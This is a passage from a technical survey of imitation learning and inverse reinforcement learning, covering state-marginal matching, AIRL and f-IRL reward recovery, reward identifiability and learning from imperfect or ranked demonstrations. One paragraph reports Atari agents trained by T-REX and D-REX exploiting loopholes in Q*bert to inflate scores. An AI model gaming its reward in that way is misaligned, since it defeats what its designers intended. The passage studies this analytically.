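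*TAD* (2026), on training robot policies from a teacher's trajectories, points out that removing action labels does not necessarily remove information about time. It also warns that a discriminator's accuracy and the robot's success at the task can diverge.

Other methods try to recover the missing actions, often with a learned inverse dynamics model, and then imitate as usual. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) presents a method that learns from state sequences without training on action labels.

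A learner can also get stuck on behaviour that only partly matches the expert's. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, used four demonstrations of a simulated car that drives to a goal and sometimes circles near it. During training, a learner may circle its starting point instead. This plausibly earns some reward because the speed and turning resemble the expert's, although the position is wrong. If the learner doesn't explore enough, it never leaves. AIRL failed on this task, but the paper's method, which compares transitions and plans ahead with the learned reward, succeeded.

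### One run and the average of many

A marginal is an average over many episodes, so a single episode need not resemble it. The coin-tossing learner in the hallways divides its time evenly between the two ends across episodes, but in any one episode it explores one hallway and ignores the other. The averaged policy from fictitious play has the same limitation, because it follows one past policy per episode.

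Mutti and colleagues analysed this difference for any objective that is a convex function of the state distribution. Let $d$ be the fraction of time spent in each state during one run, so that $\mathbb{E}[d] = \rho_\pi$. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb{E}[d] \,\Vert\, \rho_E\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(d \,\Vert\, \rho_E)\big].$$

Marginal matching minimises the left side, and the right side measures how well a typical run matches. For an ordinary reward the two sides would be equal, because the return is linear in $d$.

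In one of their examples, an expert divides its time 1/3 to 2/3 between two states, and each run lasts 12 steps. Suppose the learner can choose either state at every step. If it picks the first state with probability 1/3 each time, its state marginal matches the expert's exactly. But only 24% of its runs contain the correct 4 visits to that state, and the average KL divergence between a single run's state frequencies and the expert's is 0.044. A deterministic learner that counts its visits can make exactly 4 in every run.

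Counting requires memory, which the policies in the earlier sections lack. Mutti and colleagues show that the single-run problem becomes an ordinary MDP if each state contains the whole history so far, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. They also prove that, for objectives that do not change too sharply, the loss from optimising the average instead of $n$ actual runs shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. The bound is very loose. For two states and one run of 12 steps, it comes to about 250 at 95% confidence even with a Lipschitz constant of 1, while the KL in the example cannot exceed 1.1. Their experiments are better evidence that the difference matters. In their version of the example, only the policy with memory matched the expert in every run.

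Whether a designer should care again depends on what counts as success. If the demonstrator was collecting a reward at each step, only the average matters. But if a delivery robot has to visit two customers on every trip, visiting each on half of its trips is a failure, even if it spends the right share of its time at each address.

### When order matters

A marginal also discards the order of events, though this loss depends on what the state records. If both policies depend only on the current state, an exact match of transitions determines the probability of every sequence of states, because each step depends only on the one before. The order can be lost when the state omits something important about the past. Suppose a delivery robot has to collect a parcel before it visits the customer. If the state is position alone, a robot that goes to the customer first can have the same state marginal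 as the demonstrator, but if the state also includes whether the parcel is on board, that robot will visit states the demonstrator never did.

Video frames often omit this kind of information. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that matching individual frames does not enforce the right order or make the learner keep progressing through the task. Matching exact times also fails when the demonstrator pauses or moves at a different speed. Their method rewards the learner according to the probability that it has covered the demonstrated frames in the correct order, however long each one took. On demonstrations with such timing differences, this raised the average normalised return on Meta-World, a set of robot arm tasks, from 0.11 with the best frame-matching method to 0.50. On a simulated humanoid, the average return rose from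 6.55 to 43.3.

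## Can a matching method recover a reward that works elsewhere?

A reward can be reused when conditions change, whereas a policy may be useless once someone moves a wall or a robot loses the use of a leg. Adversarial methods already train their policies on a reward, so it would be convenient to keep that reward for reuse.

### Why the discriminator is not a reward

Once the learner matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator outputs ½ wherever they go, so a new learner trained on it gets no more reward for the expert's behaviour than for anything else in those states. Training does not constrain the output in states that neither the original learner nor the expert visits, so the new learner may find high scores there by accident.

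Stopping early doesn't help, because the discriminator only corrects the current policy. At the fork, a reward that corrects one learner's habit of going left too often would send a new learner right every time. Fu and colleagues describe the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where late in training the reward fits samples from the latest policy and can "forget" the corrections it gave earlier ones. To reduce this, they kept samples from the previous 20 rounds as negative examples.

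AIRL's $f$ converges to $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. Training on it can recover the expert's policy, but its value for each action depends on how good that action was in the original environment. If a wall moves, $f$ still gives a higher reward to the turn that suited the old layout.

### Rewards that look the same until something changes

In 1999, Ng and colleagues described a way of changing a reward without changing the best policy. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, let

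$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The added terms, known as potential shaping, cancel in pairs over a trajectory and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same whatever the learner does. We therefore cannot tell from an expert's behaviour whether its reward is $r$ or $r'$.

The reward $r'$ can fail when the dynamics change if the learner stores it as a function of state and action, because the term $\Phi(s')$ then reflects where the action used to lead. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states. From S, action $a$ leads to A and action $b$ leads to B, and the only move from either is back to S. Returning from A gives 1 point and returning from B gives $-1$. A shaped version gives 1 point for choosing $a$, $-1$ for choosing $b$ and 0 for returning. Both rewards make $a$ the best choice. If $a$ now leads to B and $b$ to A, $b$ is the best choice under the true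 reward, but a learner trained on the shaped version keeps choosing $a$ and loses a point on every trip.

### AIRL's state-only reward

To keep shaping out of the reward, Fu and colleagues split AIRL's function into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The network $g$ takes only the current state as input, and the network $h$ accounts for the shaping. After training, the designer keeps $g$ as the reward and discards $h$. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then at the optimum $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the expert's value function plus a constant. This result also requires a further condition on the environment, explained below.

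A reward is disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition rule in some set. Two theorems support learning a reward that depends only on the state, and both assume that the true reward is also state-only. First, if the environment meets the decomposability condition and the learner finds a state-only reward with the same optimal policy as the true one, then that reward equals the true one up to a constant and works under any dynamics. Conversely, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. If the demonstrator cared about effort, which depends on actions, a state-only reward would leave that out.

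The condition, called decomposability, requires every state to be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. The three-state example fails because A and B are linked through S, but S is linked to neither. Adding $c$ to the reward in S and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from the reward in A and B does not affect behaviour, because the learner visits S on every second step anyway. In a new environment where it could wait in S, a large $c$ would make it wait there forever.

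Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the condition is not always enough, because it does not specify the role of the actions. With only one action, for instance, all states can be linked, yet watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward. The condition can also fall short with several actions. If every action is as likely to lead to state X as to state Z, raising the reward in X by 1 and lowering it in Z by 1 changes no decision. Cao and colleagues prove that linked states are necessary and sufficient if the environment is deterministic, or if each state has at least as many independent actions as possible next states.

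In random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward. After the transition probabilities changed, a policy trained on that reward was optimal, while one trained on a reward that also depended on actions did little better than chance. Fu and colleagues also trained a point to reach a goal by going around the left side of a wall, then moved the wall so that only the right side was open. State-only AIRL was the one method that reached the goal consistently. When the environment did not change, however, it did worse on HalfCheetah than the version whose reward could also depend on actions, scoring 892 against 1,840.

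### How f-IRL learns a fixed reward

In f-IRL, Ni and colleagues reverse the order of dependence. In GAIL, the reward depends on the current policy. In f-IRL, the policy depends on a reward $r_\theta(s)$ with parameters $\theta$, and the learner adjusts those parameters to bring the policy's state marginal closer to the target. This needs the gradient of the divergence with respect to the reward:

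$$\nabla_\theta D_f(\rho_E \Vert \rho_\theta) = \frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}_{\tau}\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_f\big(u(s_t)\big),\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\right), \qquad h_f(u) = f(u) - u f'(u).$$

Here $\rho_\theta$ is the state marginal of the soft-optimal policy for $r_\theta$, $u = \rho_E(s)/\rho_\theta(s)$, $\alpha$ is the weight on the randomness bonus, and the covariance is over the learner's own trajectories $\tau$ of length $T$. The first sum is low for trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the learner does. The second is the gradient of a trajectory's total reward with respect to $\theta$. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward of trajectories through states that the learner visits too rarely.

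The covariance appears because a soft-optimal learner chooses whole trajectories with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. Raising the reward in one state makes every trajectory through it more likely, which also increases visits to the other states on those trajectories. The derivative of one state's frequency with respect to another state's reward is the covariance between their visit counts, divided by $\alpha T$.

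The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Train the policy on the current reward with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and collect trajectories.
2. Estimate $u$. If the target is a density, fit a density model to the learner's states. If it is a set of demonstrations, train a discriminator on states.
3. Estimate the covariance and take a gradient step on the reward.

This discriminator also ends at ½ everywhere, but here that does no harm. Once $u = 1$ in every state, the first sum is constant, so its covariance with anything is zero and the reward stops changing. Suppose the expert goes left at the fork 75% of the time, $T = 100$ and $\alpha = 1$. At convergence, the reward on the left road is higher by $\log(3)/100$, or about 0.011, per step. A new learner trained on this reward with the same randomness bonus will also go left 75% of the time.

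Ni and colleagues derive the gradient, which they call exact, from a formula for the trajectory distribution that holds only when the environment is deterministic. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe using this formula in random environments as a common misconception. In their counterexample, the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, so no reward can change where the learner goes. The true gradient is therefore zero, but the covariance generally is not. In practice there are further approximations, such as training the policy on the simulated robots for only 10 episodes between reward updates, continuing from its previous networks.

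Ni and colleagues also apply the theorem about state-only rewards to f-IRL. The theorem requires the learner to match the expert's policy, but f-IRL matches only the state marginal, which different policies can share, as the two drivers in the previous section did. Matching the state marginal is enough if the expert is soft-optimal for a state-only reward. All policies with the same state marginal then earn the same reward, so the expert must be the most random of them. The learner must be too, and there is only one such policy, so the two policies match. If the true reward also penalises effort, this argument fails, and the learner can match the states perfectly but have the wrong policy and the wrong reward.

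### Results on the original robots

The next table gives the returns that Ni and colleagues report, as a share of the expert's. They are averages over three random seeds, with negative values set to zero.

| Robot | Trajectories | BC | AIRL | f-MAX, reverse KL | Maximum-entropy IRL | f-IRL, forward KL | f-IRL, reverse KL | f-IRL, Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
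| Hopper | 4 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Hopper | 16 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Walker2d | 4 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Walker2d | 16 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
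| HalfCheetah | 16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Ant | 4 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Ant | 16 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

f-IRL clearly beats f-MAX on three of the four robots, but Ni and colleagues let every discriminator see only states, which denied f-MAX the action information it normally uses. They also report that f-MAX was very sensitive to its settings, whereas f-IRL needed little tuning. AIRL's scores of 0 to 0.19 say little about the algorithm, for the reasons given earlier.

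Maximum-entropy IRL is the more informative comparison, because it also learns a fixed reward and is much older. It performs about as well as f-IRL except on Ant with few demonstrations. Its three Ant runs with one trajectory varied so much (a standard deviation of 2,721 around a mean return of 3,179) that one or two failed runs could explain the difference. It seems that most of the benefit comes from learning a fixed reward and that the choice of divergence adds little.

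Ni and colleagues tested the learned rewards by training new policies on them from scratch. With rewards learned from one trajectory, the new policies for f-IRL reached 0.93 of the expert's return on Hopper, 0.88 on Walker2d, 1.02 on HalfCheetah and 0.82 on Ant. The new policies for maximum-entropy IRL reached 0.93, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.79. They retested AIRL's reward only on HalfCheetah, where the new policy scored −0.03. A discriminator that outputs ½ would fail this test, but a shaped reward could pass because the environment stayed the same.

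A learned reward can also help with a different task. In an empty square room, f-IRL first learned a reward for visiting every position equally often. This reward rose with distance from the starting corner. A second task then gave a reward of 1 in the far corner and 0.1 in each of the two nearer ones. Soft actor-critic alone always ended up in a nearer corner. Adding the learned reward as a shaping potential helped it reach the far corner without changing which policy was best.

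### An ant with two disabled legs

The harder test changes the agent's body. Fu and colleagues recorded a simulated four-legged ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The modified ant has to turn and crawl, so copying the old gait is useless. Ni and colleagues repeated the experiment with f-IRL.

| Method | Return on the injured ant | Share of the return from the true reward |
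|---|---|---|
| GAIL, original policy | −29.9 | below zero |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 | 41% |
| f-IRL | 141.1 | 45% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 145.5 | 46% |
| True reward | 315.5 | 100% |

The learned rewards transfer, since the ant crawls forwards. But they yield less than half of the return available from the true reward, and f-IRL does no better than maximum-entropy IRL.

The comparison is also less exact than the table makes it look. Ni and colleagues took the GAIL and AIRL figures from the earlier paper because they could not reproduce AIRL's result. They copied GAIL's score from the wrong column, giving its maze result of −29.9 instead of its injured-ant score of −58.8. Their figure for the true reward also matches the earlier paper's, which came from a different reinforcement learning algorithm. They give the number of demonstrations as 16 in one place and 32 in another. With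 up to 50 demonstrations, f-IRL's best run reached 232.5, or 74% of the true reward's return, but this is a single selected run, while the other methods' figures are averages.

Neither paper explains the shortfall. One plausible cause is that the theorems assume a match in every state, while the demonstrations cover only the states that a healthy running ant visits. An injured ant crawls through body positions that the reward network was not trained on, so the network has to extrapolate.

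### What a perfect expert leaves open

Even unlimited data from a perfect expert would not always be enough. Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards are consistent with a soft-optimal policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability. Choose any function $v$ of the state. Then

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

makes $\pi$ soft-optimal with $v$ as its value function, and every consistent reward has this form. Setting $v = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ gives AIRL's $\log \pi$, which would be the reward of an expert who never looked beyond the next action.

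Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 50 numbers. The policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves 10 unknowns, which are the values of $v$. In an experiment of this size, Cao and colleagues fitted rewards to an exactly known policy from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward.

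Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat ambiguity as harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same outcome. This holds for retraining in the original environment but can fail when the dynamics change. They also consider rewards that depend on the next state. Changing such a reward for a transition that cannot happen in the demonstrator's environment has no effect on behaviour there. The demonstrations therefore give no information about the reward for that transition, even if it is common in the new environment.

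Kim and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion for deterministic tasks with a known deadline. If every state-action pair can be reached from every other, a long enough horizon identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when the environment is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its loops have no common factor above 1. The three-state example fails again because all its loops have even length. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough to make the environment aperiodic, so a neuroscientist inferring what a mouse values from its path through a maze could meet this condition by letting the mouse stand still.

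This doesn't contradict the result about free values of $v$, which concerns an expert with an endless horizon and an unchanging policy. An expert with a deadline acts differently as the deadline approaches. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, on the second-to-last step the last two rewards matter, and so on. By observing how the expert's behaviour changes, we can separate immediate from future rewards.

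### Learning from a second expert or environment

A second discount factor can also separate them. Suppose an expert can take a detour that gives a reward of $x$ immediately and $z$ one step later, after which the episode ends, or skip it and get no reward. With $\alpha = 1$, the log odds of taking the detour are $x + \gamma z$. If an expert with $\gamma = 0.95$ takes it 73% of the time, the log odds are about 1.0, which fits any $x$ and $z$ satisfying $x + 0.95z = 1.0$. If another expert with the same reward but $\gamma = 0.25$ takes it 57% of the time, its log odds are about 0.3. The two equations give $z = 1$ and $x = 0.05$, so almost all of the detour's reward comes one step later.

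Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two experts with the same reward identify it up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough. The difference is enough when only a constant shift in one expert's values could leave both policies unchanged. In their experiment, adding a policy with $\gamma = 0.25$ to the one with $\gamma = 0.95$ recovered the true reward from all six starting points, apart from small numerical errors. They warn that if the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the requirement that the experts differ enough as a matrix rank test. It also gives conditions under which data from several experts suffice to train an optimal policy in a new environment, even though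 the reward remains ambiguous.

But the discount factors have to be known. In a toy problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), for every pair of discount factors between 0 and 1, some reward explained both experts perfectly. About 40% of those rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner free to choose any dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. If it must choose from a fixed set of environments, choosing greedily is close to optimal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the more practical case where demonstrations are hard to obtain and the available dynamics are fixed. It describes its algorithms as the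 first to choose among those dynamics with a guarantee on how many demonstrations a transferable reward requires. The ant experiments used demonstrations from only one body, so they relied entirely on the assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

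## What if the demonstrator makes mistakes or the behaviour has several explanations?

Even a flawless expert's behaviour can be consistent with several reward functions. Real demonstrators also get tired and make mistakes, and a learner that only matches their behaviour cannot distinguish those mistakes from deliberate choices.

### A ten per cent error rate

Suppose a demonstrator faces the same choice many times and picks the right option 90% of the time. Every divergence in this family is zero when the learner matches the demonstrator exactly and positive otherwise, so the learner that minimises it also picks the wrong option 10% of the time. The table shows how far learners with other error rates are from the demonstrator.

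| Learner's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 0.105 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

A learner that never errs is further from the demonstrator than one that errs twice as often, except under total variation, where they tie.

In any task, the return depends only on the state-action marginal, so a learner that gets a higher return than the demonstrator must have a different marginal and therefore a positive divergence. The bound on the return gap also implies a minimum size for this divergence. Raising the average reward per step by $\Delta$ requires an L1 distance of at least $\Delta/R_{\max}$ and, by Pinsker's inequality, a KL of at least $\Delta^2/(2R_{\max}^2)$ in either direction. For example, if right choices earn a reward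 of $+1$ and wrong ones $-1$, going from 90% to 100% correct requires a KL of at least 0.02 nats.

In practice, imitators sometimes make fewer mistakes than the demonstrator. A learner that always takes its most likely action avoids the 10% of slips. Maximum-entropy IRL fits the 90/10 split with a reward gap of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, and a learner that maximises this reward without the randomness bonus always chooses correctly. If only deterministic policies are available, reverse KL also favours the right option (a divergence of 0.105 against 2.30). But these corrections only work where mistakes are rarer than correct choices. If the demonstrator gets one junction wrong 60% of the time, all three methods raise the error rate there to 100%.

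### Frequent differences and important ones

A divergence weights differences between the learner's and the expert's behaviour by how often they occur, regardless of how much they affect the reward. Suppose an expert driver never crashes and spends equal time in two lanes. One learner matches the expert except that it spends one step in a thousand in a crash. Another never crashes but spends 60% of its time in the left lane. An ordinary step earns 1 point and a step in a crash loses 10,000.

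| Learner | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 0.1% of steps | 0.001 | 0.0003 | infinite | −9.0 |
| Prefers the left lane | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 1.0 |

Under forward KL, the harmless learner is twenty times further from the expert than the dangerous one. The bound on the return gap still holds. Since $R_{\max}$ is 10,000, the dangerous learner's L1 distance of 0.002 allows a gap of up to 20 points per step, and the actual gap is 10. But the bound is too weak to be useful when one rare event can reduce the return this much.

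Reverse KL helps here because it penalises visits to places where the expert never goes, but the penalty is smaller in practice than in theory. If the discriminator's logits cannot fall below −10, as in the experiments of Ghasemipour and colleagues, the crashes add only about 0.009 to the estimated divergence, less than half of what the lane preference adds. If the expert crashes once in 100,000 steps, the exact reverse KL is 0.0036, although the learner crashes a hundred times as often. The same penalty applies to any place the expert never visits, even a safe shortcut that the expert never discovered.

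Inferring a reward does not remove the problem. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrator does often, even when it is not optimal.

### What rankings add

To do better than the demonstrator, a learner needs some sign of which behaviour was better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, get it from a ranking of the demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, trains a reward network $\hat r(s)$ to predict which of two trajectories ranks higher:

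$$P(\tau_j \text{ ranks above } \tau_i) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises $\hat r$. Suppose a judge ranks three drivers from worst to best, and they steer out of the ditch 50%, 70% and 90% of the time respectively. A reward for leaving the ditch explains the ranking, and a learner that maximises it will steer out every time, whereas one that matches the best driver will do so only 90% of the time. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would be consistent with any demonstrations if they were unranked. But the ranking can still mislead, because if the better drivers were also faster, a reward for speed would explain it equally well.

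For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 playthroughs by partly trained agents and ranked them by true score. They trained the reward on 6,000 pairs of short clips for every game except Enduro. Short clips did not work for Enduro, so they used 2,000 pairs of thinned full-length recordings.

Later that year, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a judge. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator and then makes the clone act at random some of the time. It ranks runs with more random actions lower and passes the ranking to T-REX. The two experiments used different demonstrations, so the table gives the best demonstration for each.

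| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

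T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and D-REX did in eight of nine tasks, including two simulated robot tasks. On HalfCheetah, D-REX scored 973 against the demonstrator's 188. These figures somewhat overstate how well both methods perform, because each comes from the best of three training runs as measured by the true score.

In Q\*bert, the T-REX and D-REX agents both scored far more than the demonstrators, but someone who wanted the game played properly might not consider this an improvement. The T-REX agent found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained, and T-REX's learned reward predicted true scores poorly. The D-REX agent exploited a known loophole in the game.

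T-REX tolerates some bad rankings. On the simulated robot Hopper, it tolerated about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. Paid workers who ranked the Atari recordings from video agreed with the true scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. It also worked on most robot tasks when Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by when the agent made them during training. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies that setting, in which the demonstrator is still learning.

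D-REX assumes that noise makes behaviour worse. This is usually true, but noise disrupts bad habits as well as good ones. If a demonstrator always takes a needless detour, the noisier copies will complete it less often, and the learned reward may favour the detour, although a human judge could correct this.

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition for beating the demonstrator. Ignoring imperfect optimisation, the demonstrator's return must fall short of the best possible return by more than $2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, where $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. If the true reward is $+1$ on the road and $-1$ in the ditch, the expert driver from the first section averages 0.978 per step and a perfect driver 0.980, so the learned reward may be wrong by at most about 0.001. A poor demonstrator is much easier to beat. The clumsy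 driver, who steers back only 10% of the time, averages 0.818, which allows an error of 0.08.

A matching method can also beat its demonstrator by accident. In the D-REX experiments, GAIL scored 2,700 on Hopper, where the best demonstration scored 1,168. An exact match could not have done that, so GAIL must have deviated from the demonstrated behaviour in a way that happened to increase its return. On HalfCheetah, however, it scored 85, less than half the demonstrator's return.

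### Demonstrators of mixed skill

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has similar aims to D-REX. Other recent work compares several demonstrators and uses the differences between them instead of a ranking.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy and the same bad one in different, unknown proportions. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair. If one demonstrator follows the good policy 90% of the time and another follows it 10% of the time, pairs that probably came from the first are probably good. The learner alternates between scoring pairs and re-estimating each demonstrator's skill. It then uses the score as a reward, which it refines as it practises.

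With six demonstrators whose skill ranged from 10% to 90%, the method scored 6,085 on the four-legged Ant. GAIL scored 1,387 on the same data and 5,660 when trained on only the good part. Even when the demonstrators were good 5% to 15% of the time, the method scored 5,932. However, the data fit the method's assumption perfectly because Pan and colleagues built them by mixing two policies.

The classifier can't determine from the data which policy is good and which is bad, because swapping the two labels explains the data equally well if skills of 10% and 90% are swapped too. The score can therefore come out reversed, and an expert has to check a few pairs to find out whether it has. The main experiments used five such checks, though one worked about as well.

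Kim and colleagues instead require an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. They keep every reward that is consistent with all the limits and choose one of them. In a grid world with 20 hidden shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For maximum-entropy IRL it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the reward to the pooled behaviour of demonstrators who each missed nearly every shortcut. However, a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

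### Any goal fits some kind of irrationality

All of these methods assume something about how demonstrators go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a learner could infer how a demonstrator goes wrong from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns rewards into policies and contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy $p(R)$.

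Consider a driver who wants to be either on the road or in the ditch. There are four possible planners: do what you want, do the opposite, always return to the road, and never return. We see the driver return to the road. Four explanations fit:

- the driver wants the road and acts on it;
- the driver wants the ditch and does the opposite;
- the driver wants the road but returns out of habit;
- the driver wants the ditch but returns out of habit.

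Two of the explanations involve wanting the road and two involve wanting the ditch. If all planners and both goals were equally likely beforehand, the observation leaves the odds at 50/50. If we instead give a 70% chance to "do what you want" and 10% to each of the other planners, the probability that the driver wants the road rises to 80%, so the behaviour is evidence about the goal only because of what we assumed about the planner.

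For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that maps the reward to the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about agents that don't know the true reward. Whatever such an agent does, there is some possible reward under which its regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any planner and reward that explain a policy can generate it, since running the planner on the reward is a short extra step. The pair therefore cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

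- a planner that always outputs this policy, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that greedily takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does;
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.

A preference for simplicity therefore cannot rule these out. It also cannot determine the sign of the true reward, because reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few characters to the program. A small version of the same symmetry affected Pan and colleagues' classifier.

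For a rational expert, demonstrations in other environments or with other discount factors can narrow down the reward. They don't help here, because the reversed planner and reward produce the same behaviour as the originals in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the explanation a sensible person would give is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for this but don't prove it, partly on the grounds that a good account of human bias must include a lot of detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate as opposed to wine. The whole argument also depends on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined. But the result about the sign does not need the claim about complexity, because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its reversal would be almost as simple.

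### What a wrong model of the demonstrator costs

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano supposes that a learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers it a wide-open problem to infer any reasonable account of what that person wants, even with these advantages. A perfectly accurate model of the person leads to "human mimicry and no farther", which is also where every divergence between learner and demonstrator is zero. To do better, the learner needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to discard. It cannot get this model by improving its predictive accuracy, because the mistakes are part of the behaviour it has to predict.

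Christiano accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong the error model can be before the inferred goal is wrong too, for the three standard models and assuming unlimited data. A model that treats the demonstrator as perfectly optimal tolerates no misspecification. The Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, still recovers a reward with the right optimal policies if the best actions are always the ones the demonstrator is most likely to take. This same condition let the imitators above clean up a 10% error rate but not a 60% one. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models can be wrong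 only about the amount of randomness in the demonstrator's behaviour.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Suppose a person with $\gamma = 0.5$ accepts a treat worth 1 now that brings a loss of 1.5 on the next step, because its value to them is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. An observer who assumes $\gamma = 0.95$ concludes that the treat is worth having over the longer term, but its value at that discount factor is $1 - 1.425 = -0.425$.

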